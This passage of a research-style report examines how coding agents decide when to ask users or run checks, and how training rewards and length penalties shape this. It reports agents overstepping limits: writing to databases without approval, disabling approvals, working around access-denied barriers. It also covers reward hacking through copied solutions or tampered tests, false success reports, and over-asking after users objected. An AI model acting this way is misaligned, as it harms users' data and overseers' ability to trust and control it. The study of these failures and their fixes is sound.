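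Nobody was harmed, because other models simulated every tool response. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour. Even so, how often an agent asks for permission is a poor measure of whether it waits for approval.

### How the developers test for this

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, describes an early test of destructive actions. Simple requests such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run commands that destroy data. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt this when they found edits the user had made during the session. In the like-button task, for example, the user might correct a caption on the photo page while the agent is working on the same file. The agent would then find a change it did not make, and restoring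 the old file would remove both the conflict and the user's correction.

To train the model out of this, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent if it did not revert them. It also instructed Codex to clear up such conflicts with the user before continuing. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* reports that scores on a new test of whether models avoid destructive actions rose from 66% to 76% and then 88% across successive models. The review points out that the best model still failed 12% of the time. That figure is a share of test tasks and does not measure how often the model destroys data in ordinary work.

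By September 2026, OpenAI was testing a wider range of consequential actions. For the GPT-6 Astra card, it placed agents in realistic workplace software for email, messaging, project management and sales. The tasks contained ambiguous instructions, easily confused items and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, which is a list of when the agent must pause for the user's approval, such as before a purchase. Users get the policy by default.

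| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

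With the policy, Sol made about four-fifths fewer unauthorised transactions, so in most of those cases it could avoid the transaction once it had instructions about when to stop. Astra made far fewer such errors even without the policy. OpenAI trained Astra both to be careful with consequential actions and to follow the policy, and the results do not separate the two effects.

The 0.0% for destructive actions comes from different tasks than the series that ended at 88%, so it does not continue that series. Despite that score, Astra may still overstep. OpenAI also took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex and had each model redo the last turn, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

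One of Astra's flagged cases resembles the start of the PocketOS incident. An employee asked it to add fake users to a staging workspace. When Astra couldn't get access the normal way, it tried to write the users directly into the database through an administrative connection, without asking. In another case, an employee wanted a helper that would run every hour to repair failing code checks and merge the results. Astra gave the helper every available permission and switched off the approvals for individual actions.

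OpenAI has a separate test for this kind of workaround. Each run begins just after the agent has met a barrier it is supposed to respect, such as an "access denied" error. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations are low-stakes, but 19% is much less reassuring than the zeros in the table.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra's largest gains came on tests resembling a security incident OpenAI had already suffered, and that its advantage in realistic work settings is only two- to threefold. The two- to threefold figure is correct for the default setting, where the overall rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. Without the confirmation policy, the rate fell more than fivefold.

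One available comparison for Anthropic's models comes from a competitor, OpenAI. It reports that on an internal test of difficult business tasks, Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol and 74.7% less often than Claude Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1's rate was a little under half of Sol's. OpenAI used this test while it was still training Astra, which may have favoured its own model.

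The workplace table counts only harmful outcomes, so an agent that asked for confirmation before every click would score very well on it, even though it would soon frustrate its users.

### Users who want fewer questions

Some developers in the logged sessions had the opposite complaint to Crane's. Tang and colleagues found agents that kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop, sometimes after repeated objections. The same category of broken constraints includes agents that marked tasks as done without the explicit approval a developer had asked for. The study does not count the two separately, so it does not show which is more common.

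Unnecessary questions can also make the important ones less effective. A user who has approved forty harmless edits may approve a deletion without reading it, or turn approvals off. The July file deletions mostly happened in full-access mode. Sottiaux did not say in the statement why those users had chosen it, but an obvious attraction is being able to leave the agent unattended.

An agent should interrupt the user with a question when the answer could change what it does and it cannot find the answer itself. In the like-button task, the agent should not ask whether the old "likes" column contains data, because it can look, but perhaps only the user knows whether anyone still needs that data. The harm a wrong guess could do also matters. Deleting the column may destroy the old data permanently, whereas the user can have a wrong button colour changed in a minute, so the agent can choose a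 colour itself and mention it in the report.

The question also has to give the user enough information to decide. Crane would have learned almost nothing from "May I fix the credential problem?" A useful version, which Crane could have answered in one word, would have been: "The credentials don't match. I could delete this storage volume, but I haven't confirmed that it is used only for staging, and I would need a token I found in another file. Should I?"

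When a user says "stop asking", the agent still has to work out which actions the user means. If the user says it after a string of questions about small edits, they probably mean that the agent may make small edits without approval, not that it may delete a production database. The agent can respect the request by continuing with the edits and asking again only before an action that the user could not undo.

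## When a check is worth its cost to the user and to the agent

Some checks are not worth doing, because a test run takes time and money and a question interrupts the user. A simple calculation shows when a check is worthwhile, and why a check that the user should want can still lower an agent's score in training. Numbers not credited to a study are illustrative.

### The user's side

Suppose the agent has written the code for the like button and could run the tests before it reports. Let p be the probability that the code is wrong, and d the probability that the tests expose an existing error and the agent fixes it. An error that slips through costs the user L, and the check costs c. The tests save the user p × d × L on average, so the user should want them when

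p × d × L > c

If the code is wrong one time in ten (p = 0.1) and the tests lead to a fix in 80% of those cases (d = 0.8), a test run prevents an error in 8% of sessions. If the run costs the user 10 cents in fees and waiting, it is worthwhile when an error would cost them more than $1.25. A broken "like" button would probably waste more than that in someone's time.

A second check is worth less because the first has already reduced the chance of an error, p, from 0.1 to 0.02. Even if the second check catches 80% of what the first one missed, it prevents an error in only 1.6% of sessions, so the loss from an error, L, has to exceed $6.25 for the check to be worth its cost. Rerunning the same tests would be worth even less, because they would miss the same errors again.

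Checks can also be expensive. *Sherlock* (2025), a study of verifiers in multi-step agent work, found that adding a verifier could multiply the cost by up to 53.2 and the delay by up to 28.9, mainly because of extra model calls.

The value of d can be much lower than it appears. In the unfinished conversion that Greenblatt described, the existing tests passed without running any of the new code, so d was zero for errors in that code. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which a testing tool that uses few resources sometimes deteriorates without the agent being told. As evidence of a fault grows, the best choice switches from that tool to a more robust check that uses more resources, or to no check at all if the robust check would use more resources than it saves by preventing errors.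 The results come from simulations, so they don't estimate how often real tools fail this way.

### The agent's side

An agent in training does not bear the user's loss. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 if a grader accepts its work and 0 otherwise, minus a small charge for every token it produces, called a length penalty. An error now lowers the reward only if the grader would have noticed it. Call the probability of that g. The check raises the agent's average reward when

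p × d × g > c

where c is now the length penalty for the check. If the check takes 1,000 tokens and each token costs 0.00001, c is 0.01. With a grader that notices half of all errors (g = 0.5), the check gains 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04, so it pays. With a grader that notices one error in ten, it gains only 0.008, so the agent scores slightly better without it. The break-even point is g = 0.125.

The code, the tests and the user's loss are the same in both cases, so a user who would lose $50 from an error should want the check either way. But with the weaker grader, the agent scores higher in training if it skips the check.

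This result requires both the weak grader and the length penalty. Without the length penalty, the check would gain 0.008, so the reward would slightly favour checking. With the better grader and the length penalty, a second check as good as the first would gain 0.008 but lose 0.01 to the penalty, so the agent would do best to check once.

The agent doesn't have to do this arithmetic itself. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on reinforcement learning, argues that reward shapes a model's habits of thought and need not produce a model that values reward for its own sake. A model trained mostly on tasks where checking did not improve its score could acquire a habit of finishing quickly, and keep it when a user gives it a task where errors have serious consequences. A model that acquired a habit of testing could likewise keep it when nobody inspects the work. A difference as small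 as 0.002 per attempt might have little effect on a model's habits, because scores vary far more than that by chance.

### When the loss is a catastrophe

The gap between what a check is worth to the user and to the agent is much wider for a confirmation step. Suppose the agent is about to delete the old "likes" column, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this destroys data worth $1,000,000. The user's expected loss is $1,000, far more than the value of a minute spent answering a question. But the agent can lose at most its reward of 1, so its expected loss is at most 0.001. Asking a 200-token question would reduce its reward by 0.002, twice the most it could gain by asking.

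When an agent is rewarded only for success, a catastrophe is no worse for it than a failed task. The agent scores 0 whether it destroys the company's records or misspells a variable name.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies a similar problem in accident law, where people and companies may cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident with a $100,000 liability exactly like one with a $30,000 liability. In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss. A risk-neutral injurer who is liable for any harm but cannot pay for all of it considers only the assets they could lose, not the full loss. They therefore take too little care, and none at all if their assets are small enough. The agent in the example is like an injurer whose total assets are one point.

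Asking a question uses tokens and may also lower the agent's score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that if a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", a model maximises its expected score by guessing. Requests for clarification also earn 0 under such grading. The paper lists SWE-bench, a widely used test of program repair, among the benchmarks that grade this way. If a training task has no user to reply, an agent that stops to ask loses a good chance of earning the point.

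The paper's remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the model's expected score only if its confidence is above t. For t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. In the test-run example, an error that the grader notices would then lower the agent's score by 10 points instead of 1, and the check would gain the agent 0.08 points even with the weaker grader. A catastrophe would need a far larger deduction. If a finished task is worth $100 to the user and one point to the agent, a loss of $1,000,000 corresponds to 10,000 points.

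### How much a question is worth

The $1,000 is an upper limit on what the question is worth to the user. *Value of Information* (2026) sets out a more exact rule for agents that can ask questions. The agent estimates how well its best action would turn out on average if it acted now, and how well it could do if it heard the answer first, averaged over the possible answers. The difference is the value of the question, and the agent asks only if that value exceeds the cost of asking.

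The agent's best action without asking may be a safe one. Perhaps it could leave the old column alone and store the likes elsewhere, with an extra hour of work worth $60. Asking is then worth just under $60, since the agent can save at most that hour by asking. An agent has less reason to interrupt the user when it can avoid the danger with little extra work.

The value of a prompt also depends on whether the user reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command while 1,053 paid testers did coding work. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. At these rates, a prompt about the $1,000 risk saves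 the user $136 on average, or about $50 late in a long session, while the reviewer saves $890.

The testers might have been more careful on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support making the automatic reviewer its default. But even $50 is well above the cost of answering one question, and the problem is asking too many. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls and classed only 0.8% of the actions as apparently irreversible, including ordinary steps such as emailing a customer. At 30 seconds each, approving 1,000 calls takes a user more than eight hours. Approving only the eight that appear irreversible takes four minutes, and the user is more likely to read them.

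### Why many skips are right

There is good evidence that models often check their reasoning more than they need to. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how four models solved competition mathematics problems. They divided each written solution into steps and had GPT-5 mark those where the model evaluated or revised its own reasoning. These often made up around a third of all steps.

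GPT-5 then sorted the marked steps by purpose. In a "rethink", the model changes its approach, for instance by switching from algebra to a geometric argument. In a "recheck", it tests a result it already has, perhaps by repeating a multiplication or putting a solution back into the equation. For Qwen3-8B, a small model, 40% to 58% of the marked steps were rechecks, and the share was higher on the easier problem sets.

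About 85% to 95% of the rechecks changed nothing. A human expert who labelled 1,000 of the marked steps agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them and found that 54 of 482 rechecks (11%) corrected an error.

The share of rechecks that correct an error is an estimate of p × d. GPT-5's labels imply a share of 5% to 15%, which is close to the 8% in the worked example. Some of the results that didn't change may still be wrong, because a recheck can miss a real error. Whether a 10% chance of a correction justifies a recheck depends on how much harm the error would do and how much effort the check takes.

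Long and colleagues therefore measured what happens when models check less. A small classifier flagged sentences that begin a recheck. In one condition, the software inserted an instruction to move on into the model's reasoning every time. In the selective condition, the software looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in a collection of 10,000 past cases and intervened only if more than 80% of those 30 had been unnecessary. Neither condition targeted rethinks.

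| Model | Accuracy: normal | All rechecks suppressed | Selective | Tokens: normal | All rechecks suppressed | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.95% | 79.56% | 81.43% | 11,361 | 10,071 | 10,386 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.66% | 64.21% | 65.78% | 8,386 | 7,467 | 7,736 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.91% | 81.21% | 83.48% | 10,293 | 8,988 | 9,379 |

Suppressing every recheck shortened the solutions by 11% to 13% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points. Selective suppression shortened them by 8% to 9% and left accuracy about the same. The abstract reports savings of up to 20.3% for the selective method, but in the detailed results that figure is for full suppression, and the selective method's maximum is 16.8%.

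With the earlier penalty of 0.00001 per token, Qwen3-8B's rechecks roughly broke even as a group, since suppressing them all saved 0.0129 in penalties and lost 0.0139 in accuracy. But some were much more valuable than others. Selective suppression achieved about three-quarters of that saving with no loss of accuracy. The rechecks it kept used about 315 tokens per solution and seem to have added nearly two percentage points of accuracy. These differences are small enough for chance to matter. With selective suppression, QwQ-32B gained 4.2 points on one year's AIME, a 30-problem mathematics contest, and lost 2.9 on the next year's.

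Stopping a model at its first answer is a cruder way to save tokens. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that models mostly reaffirm their first answer in what they write afterward. But in figures Long and colleagues reproduce from that study, cutting Qwen3-8B off at its first answer shortened its solutions by 29.9% and lowered its score by 3.8 points. Long and colleagues suggest that the cutoff also removes the rethinking the model needs on hard problems.

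### From mathematics problems to actions

Coding agents show a similar pattern, though the evidence is less clear. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 500 program-repair tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When the researchers told Kimi not to write new tests, it used 49% fewer input tokens and solved 304 tasks instead of 317. With the same instruction, DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner used 33% fewer input tokens and solved 291 tasks instead of 300.

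Neither drop was statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi, so Chen and colleagues do not conclude that the agents work equally well without writing new tests. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests, so the study measures the value of writing extra tests and does not support running none.

A model that rechecks its own reasoning may repeat its mistake, whereas a test executes the code and can return a result the model did not expect. A passing test is useful even though it changes nothing in the code, because it supports the agent's report.

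The largest difference is in L, the loss from an error. On a mathematics benchmark, every wrong answer loses one mark, so an agent can decide which checks to skip based only on how often similar checks were useful. An agent that applied the selective rule to deletions would skip the confirmation unless at least six of the 30 most similar deletions had needed one. But if a harmful deletion would cost $1,000,000, the agent should ask even when only one deletion in 1,000 is harmful.

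## Rewards that depend only on the final result

A success-only reward depends on the final result, not on how the agent reached it. For a coding agent, the score usually comes from tests that the training software runs on the finished code. *CodeMidas* (2026), for example, trains coding agents on test results, with no other model judging the work. Such a reward gives no credit for checking itself, so it is an obvious possible cause when agents skip checks. But if checking helps an agent succeed more often, the usual training method reinforces it.

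### Eight attempts at one task

Group-based policy training is a form of reinforcement learning in which the "policy" is the model's way of choosing what to do next. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of the same name, describes a widely used version. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and a program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. The program then calculates each attempt's advantage, which is how well it did compared with the rest of its group. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, with a limit on how much one update can change the model.

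The advantage is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the like button. It runs the tests before reporting in four of them and skips the tests in the other four. If all eight buttons work, every reward is 1 and the mean is 1, so every advantage is zero. Training on this group therefore doesn't change how often the model runs tests.

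Now suppose the button is harder to build. All four attempts with a test run succeed because the agent finds and fixes its errors, but two of the four without a test run fail. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Attempts | Rewards | Advantages | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with a test run | 1, 1, 1, 1 | +0.58 each | +0.58 |
| Four without | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, −1.73 | −0.58 |

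Training on this group makes test runs more frequent, although the reward does not directly depend on them. The two attempts that succeeded without a test run also get an advantage of +0.58, which applies to every token in the attempt, so the method works only on average, over many groups.

Rewarding only the final result can also work slowly. In the earlier example, the code was wrong one time in ten without a check and one time in fifty with one. At those rates, all eight attempts succeed in about 60% of groups, even if the grader notices every error. Those groups provide no information about checking, and their share grows as the model improves, so a model that rarely makes mistakes gets little training in looking for them.

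### Self-checking grew without a reward of its own

The DeepSeek report is the best-known evidence that outcome rewards can increase checking. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic problems, rewarding only correct final results and a required format. Three experts chose ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify". During training, the model's use of these words rose five- to sevenfold, while its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

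Counting words is a rough way to measure checking. The list includes "but" and "however", and the model's responses became much longer, which would raise the counts even without more checking. The word "wait" became much more frequent after step 8,000, but DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200. Training may also have made an existing habit more frequent rather than creating it. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites work that found models reflecting on their answers at "epoch 0", before this kind of training began.

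Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATURN*, used the same kind of training on logic puzzles. Each puzzle asks for a set of true and false values that satisfies a list of conditions, so the natural way to check an answer is to go through the conditions again. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. One of the trained models gradually wrote longer responses. In an example from a separate mathematics test, another trained model verified an intermediate conclusion and solved the problem, while the model it was trained from skipped the verification and got the problem wrong. Liu and colleagues give selected examples of this and do not count how often it happened.

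These results come from problems where the grader can recognise a correct answer and the model has plenty of room to write. Under those conditions, a reward based only on success does not by itself favour skipping checks. But when every attempt succeeds, that reward does not preserve checks either, and any other component of the reward can then determine what the model learns.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes this problem worse. Suppose all eight buttons work, but the developer also scores how well each report reads, and the four attempts without a test run score 0.01 higher because their reports are simpler. The standard deviation is 0.005, so those attempts get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. This trivial difference in style has more influence than the two failures had in the harder task. A small length penalty would have the same effect.

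Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the company's coding model, gives this as a reason for leaving out the division. Without the division, the advantages in the example would be +0.005 and −0.005, compared with averages of +0.25 and −0.25 in the harder task, so the style score would still favour skipping, but with one-fiftieth of the harder task's strength.

### Where the grader cannot see the skip

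In some training set-ups, skipping verification earns more reward even when effort isn't penalized. This can happen when the grader judges the work by the agent's report. Suppose the grader is a model that accepts any confident report. The agent runs the tests in four of its eight attempts. In one of these, the tests fail, the agent cannot repair the fault, and it says so. The grader rejects that attempt and accepts the other seven, though some of the untested buttons may have the same fault. The attempts with a test run now average −0.38 and those without average +0.38, because the agent lost reward when it found a problem and reported it.

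Real graders can be nearly this easy to mislead. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether language models could recognise sessions in which an agent wrongly claimed success. In 9,876 sessions from a benchmark of customer-service-style tasks, no combination of five judge models and five prompting methods scored above 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges relied on confident closing language. A simple detector based on word frequencies scored 0.83, so the sessions contained signs of false success that the judges missed.

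*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. During training, it began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate. The paper also cites a test in which persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, so persuasive wording alone does not fool every judge. A grader that trusts ordinary reports can still miss many problems, since Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them.

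A different problem is that an agent may have no user to ask during training. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, says that most agent training takes place in controlled settings where tests determine success. Researchers often rewrite tasks to suit the tests, or remove tasks that they cannot grade automatically.

Suppose the request for a like button leaves out whether visitors must sign in. In four attempts the agent stops to ask, gets no answer and earns 0. In the other four it guesses, and two of the guesses match the tests and earn 1. The mean reward is 0.25. Measured in standard deviations from that mean, the attempts that guess average +0.58 and those that ask average −0.58. If the software instead sends an automatic "continue", the question may only waste a turn. Either way, the model is never trained on an attempt where asking led to a better result, which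 is the main reason to ask.

The damage can also fall outside what the grader checks. Tests of the like button would not normally check for old data in a column that the new button doesn't use. In eight attempts, an agent could delete the column four times and preserve it four times, and all eight would pass, so the reward would favour neither choice. If preserving the data made the task harder and one of the careful attempts failed, the reward would favour deletion. OpenAI's training exercise with conflicting edits, described earlier, closed one such gap by rewarding Codex for leaving the user's changes alone.

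The Qwen Team found a similar gap for shortcuts in program repair. Its tests checked only the final state of the code, so they could not distinguish the agent's own fix from a copied one. On the training tasks, 60.0% of all attempts passed, compared with 72.3% of those in which the agent retrieved a copy of the solution. Only 41.5% passed when the agent tampered with the testing software, after the team had removed several known weaknesses from the environment.

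Rewarding only success would therefore probably encourage the copying and discourage the tampering, though both are illegitimate. The percentages do not prove this, because they combine results from different tasks, while training compares attempts at the same task. Agents may, for example, tamper more often when a task is hard.

### Two conjectures about today's agents

Developers publish little about how they grade each training task, so it is uncertain whether any of this explains the skips in real sessions. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt tentatively guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded agents for leaving out parts where a failure would be obvious, and for not mentioning the omission. A grader might notice a broken feature but overlook a missing one, especially if the agent's report is long and lists many accomplishments.

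Greenblatt makes a related guess about why the agents are reluctant to test a whole program. If failing tests went together with low rewards in training, a model could learn to avoid tests that might fail. Greenblatt adds that poor engineering judgement probably contributes. Both guesses fit the behaviour Greenblatt saw, but that behaviour prompted them, so it is not an independent test of either.

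Tang and colleagues found that the shares of misreports and broken constraints in their logs rose, while the shares of faulty code and wrong diagnoses fell. They offer a similar explanation, that current rewards may favour correct code and responses that sound complete because developers can measure these more easily than honest reporting or obedience to a user's constraints. Their data come from finished sessions and don't show how the models were trained.

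A direct test would train copies of one model on the same tasks, some with feedback on individual claims in their reports and some without, and compare how they report their work. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues still listed such a test as future work.

### Rewarding the check itself

Developers can instead make the reward depend on what the agent does along the way. While training a Qwen model on program repair, the Qwen Team used a monitor to check the model's commands, network access and edits against a list of shortcut patterns, such as searching for the original fix. A match reduced the reward. After each training interval, another agent reviewed recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the list.

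On three program-repair benchmarks, the model trained without the monitor passed with a shortcut in 28.57% of attempts and without one in 40.22%. For the model trained with the monitor, the figures were 0.56% and 60.53%. The total pass rate was lower with the monitor (61.1% instead of 68.8%), so a benchmark that counts only passes would give a lower rank to the model that used fewer shortcuts. The same monitor counted the shortcuts in the evaluation, so any shortcut missing from its list would have counted as a legitimate success.

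Penalties can also discourage legitimate work. Greenblatt suspects that the agent in the unfinished conversion to asynchronous code kept the old functions partly because training had penalized it for changing tests.

Two studies from October 2026 reward checking in models that judge other agents' work. Such a judge can inspect the evidence or go straight to a verdict, which is much the same choice a coding agent faces. *VeriCUA* (2026) concerns a judge of agents that operate graphical interfaces. The judge can probe the finished result, for instance to see whether a setting was saved. If the reward depends only on the verdict, a lucky guess scores as well as a correct verdict based on evidence. The training also used only one judging attempt per result, so there was no second attempt to show whether probing had been necessary. *VeriCUA* therefore bases part of the reward on whether the judge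 probed at all, in order to teach it to stop once it has enough evidence.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trains a judge of program code. In a diagnostic run, the judge's training reward rose while its accuracy on separate validation cases stayed between 56% and 58%. The final design gives little credit for correctly rejecting a program unless the judge also supplies a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. Because counterexamples are hard to find, the judge also receives 0.05 for writing code that runs and another 0.10 if that code produces a legal input. These partial rewards help the judge get started, but it can receive them without finding any fault. An agent rewarded for each test it runs could likewise run tests irrelevant to its changes.

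Cursor trains a commercial coding model with behaviour rewards as well as rewards for correctness. It rewards coding style and communication, and penalises poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. An agent can avoid that penalty by finishing the items or by not writing a list. Cursor watches for unwanted habits during training and sometimes adds a reward to correct them. For example, the model at one stage began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments.

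### Rewarding questions

A bonus for asking works only if some attempts in a group earn it and others do not. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) illustrates this with a small model whose simulated user sometimes left out information. The researchers had already trained the model with a user who left nothing out, and they then trained it for 40 more steps with a bonus of 0.1 added to the task reward. In one version, the model earned the bonus for trying to recover from a gap in any way, including asking for the missing information. In the other, it earned the bonus only if it recovered the missing value.

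The bonus provided a training signal different from the task reward in only 6.6% of groups in the first version and 1.9% in the second. If every attempt or no attempt in a group earns the bonus, subtracting the group's mean cancels it out. In the first version, 36% of the bonuses went to routine questions after the user's opening message. *Not Every User Says It All* concludes that the reward was too sparse to teach the behaviour.

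Instructing the agent to ask questions made it ask five times as often after an incomplete reply, but did not make it succeed more often. When the researchers replayed sessions from the point where information was missing, asking at every gap recovered 12% of the benefit of having the full reply, while asking a single question at the right point recovered 41%.

Simulated users can also be too helpful. In preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user responded to vague questions by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. The agent soon learned to keep asking whether the user wanted to add anything else. The researchers then trained it with a stricter simulated user and kept the more cooperative one for the final test.

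*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports better results from training a model to ask useful questions about incomplete software requests. Its reward requires that questions not be redundant, and most of the model's outputs failed this condition early in training. The trained model averaged 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5, and achieved similar task success. With its questions, 36.8% of tasks succeeded, 88% of the rate when the full request was available from the start. The simulated user answered directly from the full request, so it always knew what it wanted, whereas Crane might have needed time to find out what was on the storage volume.

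Real users are another source of feedback. The Qwen Team had a model label software engineers' reactions to a coding assistant and used the labels in training, which improved results on five internal benchmarks. After the opening requests, 20.0% of the engineers' messages were negative and 3.5% were positive. This kind of feedback misses unsupported claims that users believe, because users do not object to them.

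### Rewarding honest reports

An agent can do good work but describe it inaccurately. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong branch of the project, and reported "Done". A reward based on the tests would have given the attempt full credit.

Yang and colleagues propose scoring an agent's report separately from its work. An evaluator would compare three reports on the same recorded session: one that overstates the result, one that is accurate, and one so cautious that it leaves out real progress. All three would get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate one would score well for reporting. The cautious report is included because a reward that only punishes false claims would teach agents to claim less. An agent that skipped the tests could avoid the penalty by not mentioning tests.

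Training on such a score requires an automatic way to check claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the session's record. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims in their sample, and human annotators had also marked 91% of the claims it flagged. When simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%.

Even the better detector could distort agents' behaviour if it were used as a reward. It misses about one bad claim in eight, so agents could learn to word their claims in ways that it misses. It also raises false alarms. One agent reported that installing a software package had created a certain file, as such installations normally do, but the detector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. An agent trained on false alarms like this might start confirming things that nobody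 doubts. Yang and colleagues also warn that agents might evade the detector, and say it remains to be tested whether such feedback makes reports more accurate without reducing progress on the task.

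## Length penalties and charges per step

When every attempt at a task succeeds, the rest of the reward determines what the model learns. Often the rest is a length penalty, which deducts reward for each token, tool call, turn or second. Every check uses some of these, so this penalty is the most direct way training could teach an agent to skip checks to save effort.

### Why developers charge for length

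Training a model on outcomes tends to lengthen its answers, which costs money and keeps the user waiting. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that DeepSeek-R1 spends several seconds thinking before it gives the sum of 3 and 4.

*An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an unfinished coding model from the company Cognition. The model had learned to work for more turns on hard problems, but its developers also noticed "excessive self-verification" when they used it themselves. It ran so many commands that a user might have to approve one every 10 to 20 seconds. One improvement they list over the previous model is that it avoids writing unnecessary unit tests.

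A developer who adds a length penalty may want to remove some checks, often with good reason, since most rechecks in mathematics change nothing. But a plain length penalty applies equally to useful and useless checks of the same length.

### How the charge enters the reward

In the formulas below, L is the length of an attempt in tokens, and C is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The simplest form is the fixed charge per token from the earlier examples:

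reward = C − c × L

where c is the charge for each token.

A relative penalty compares an attempt with the other successful attempts at the same task. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a write-up of experiments on small open models, uses this version:

reward = C × (1 − α × σ(z)), where z = (L − mean length) ÷ standard deviation of the lengths

The mean and standard deviation cover only the successful attempts. The function σ turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because z measures length in standard deviations, the penalty doesn't depend on the absolute difference in length. If half the successful attempts are ten tokens longer than the other half, their penalty is the same as if they were 10,000 tokens longer.

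Developers can also set a target length T and charge only for what exceeds it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, use

reward = r − λ × max(0, L/T − 1)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The training software raises λ while the model's answers are longer than the target on average, and lowers it when they are shorter. A check that fits within the target costs nothing.

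Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, instead add a bonus of 0.5 to a correct answer that stays within the target length. If a check pushes the answer one token over the target, the answer loses the whole bonus. A harsher variant cuts the answer off at the target length and marks it wrong.

The last main form scales the penalty to the difficulty of the task. Ling and colleagues use length itself as a sign of difficulty. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

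reward = 1 + α ÷ L^γ

With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, adding a 1,000-token check lowers the reward by 0.037 for a 1,000-token answer but by only 0.002 for a 10,000-token answer.

Liu and colleagues measure difficulty by how often the model succeeds. In one version of their method, the software sorts tasks into easy, medium and hard, and regularly recalculates a target length for each level. With eight attempts per task, a task is easy if at least six succeed. The target for easy tasks is the shortest length within which one of those six should fit, so only about a sixth of attempts have to be that short. Hard tasks may have a single success, so their target has to be long enough for nearly every attempt. The developers also set a minimum for the targets. Above that minimum, an agent that adds a check to an easy task will often miss the bonus.

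### The eight attempts with a charge

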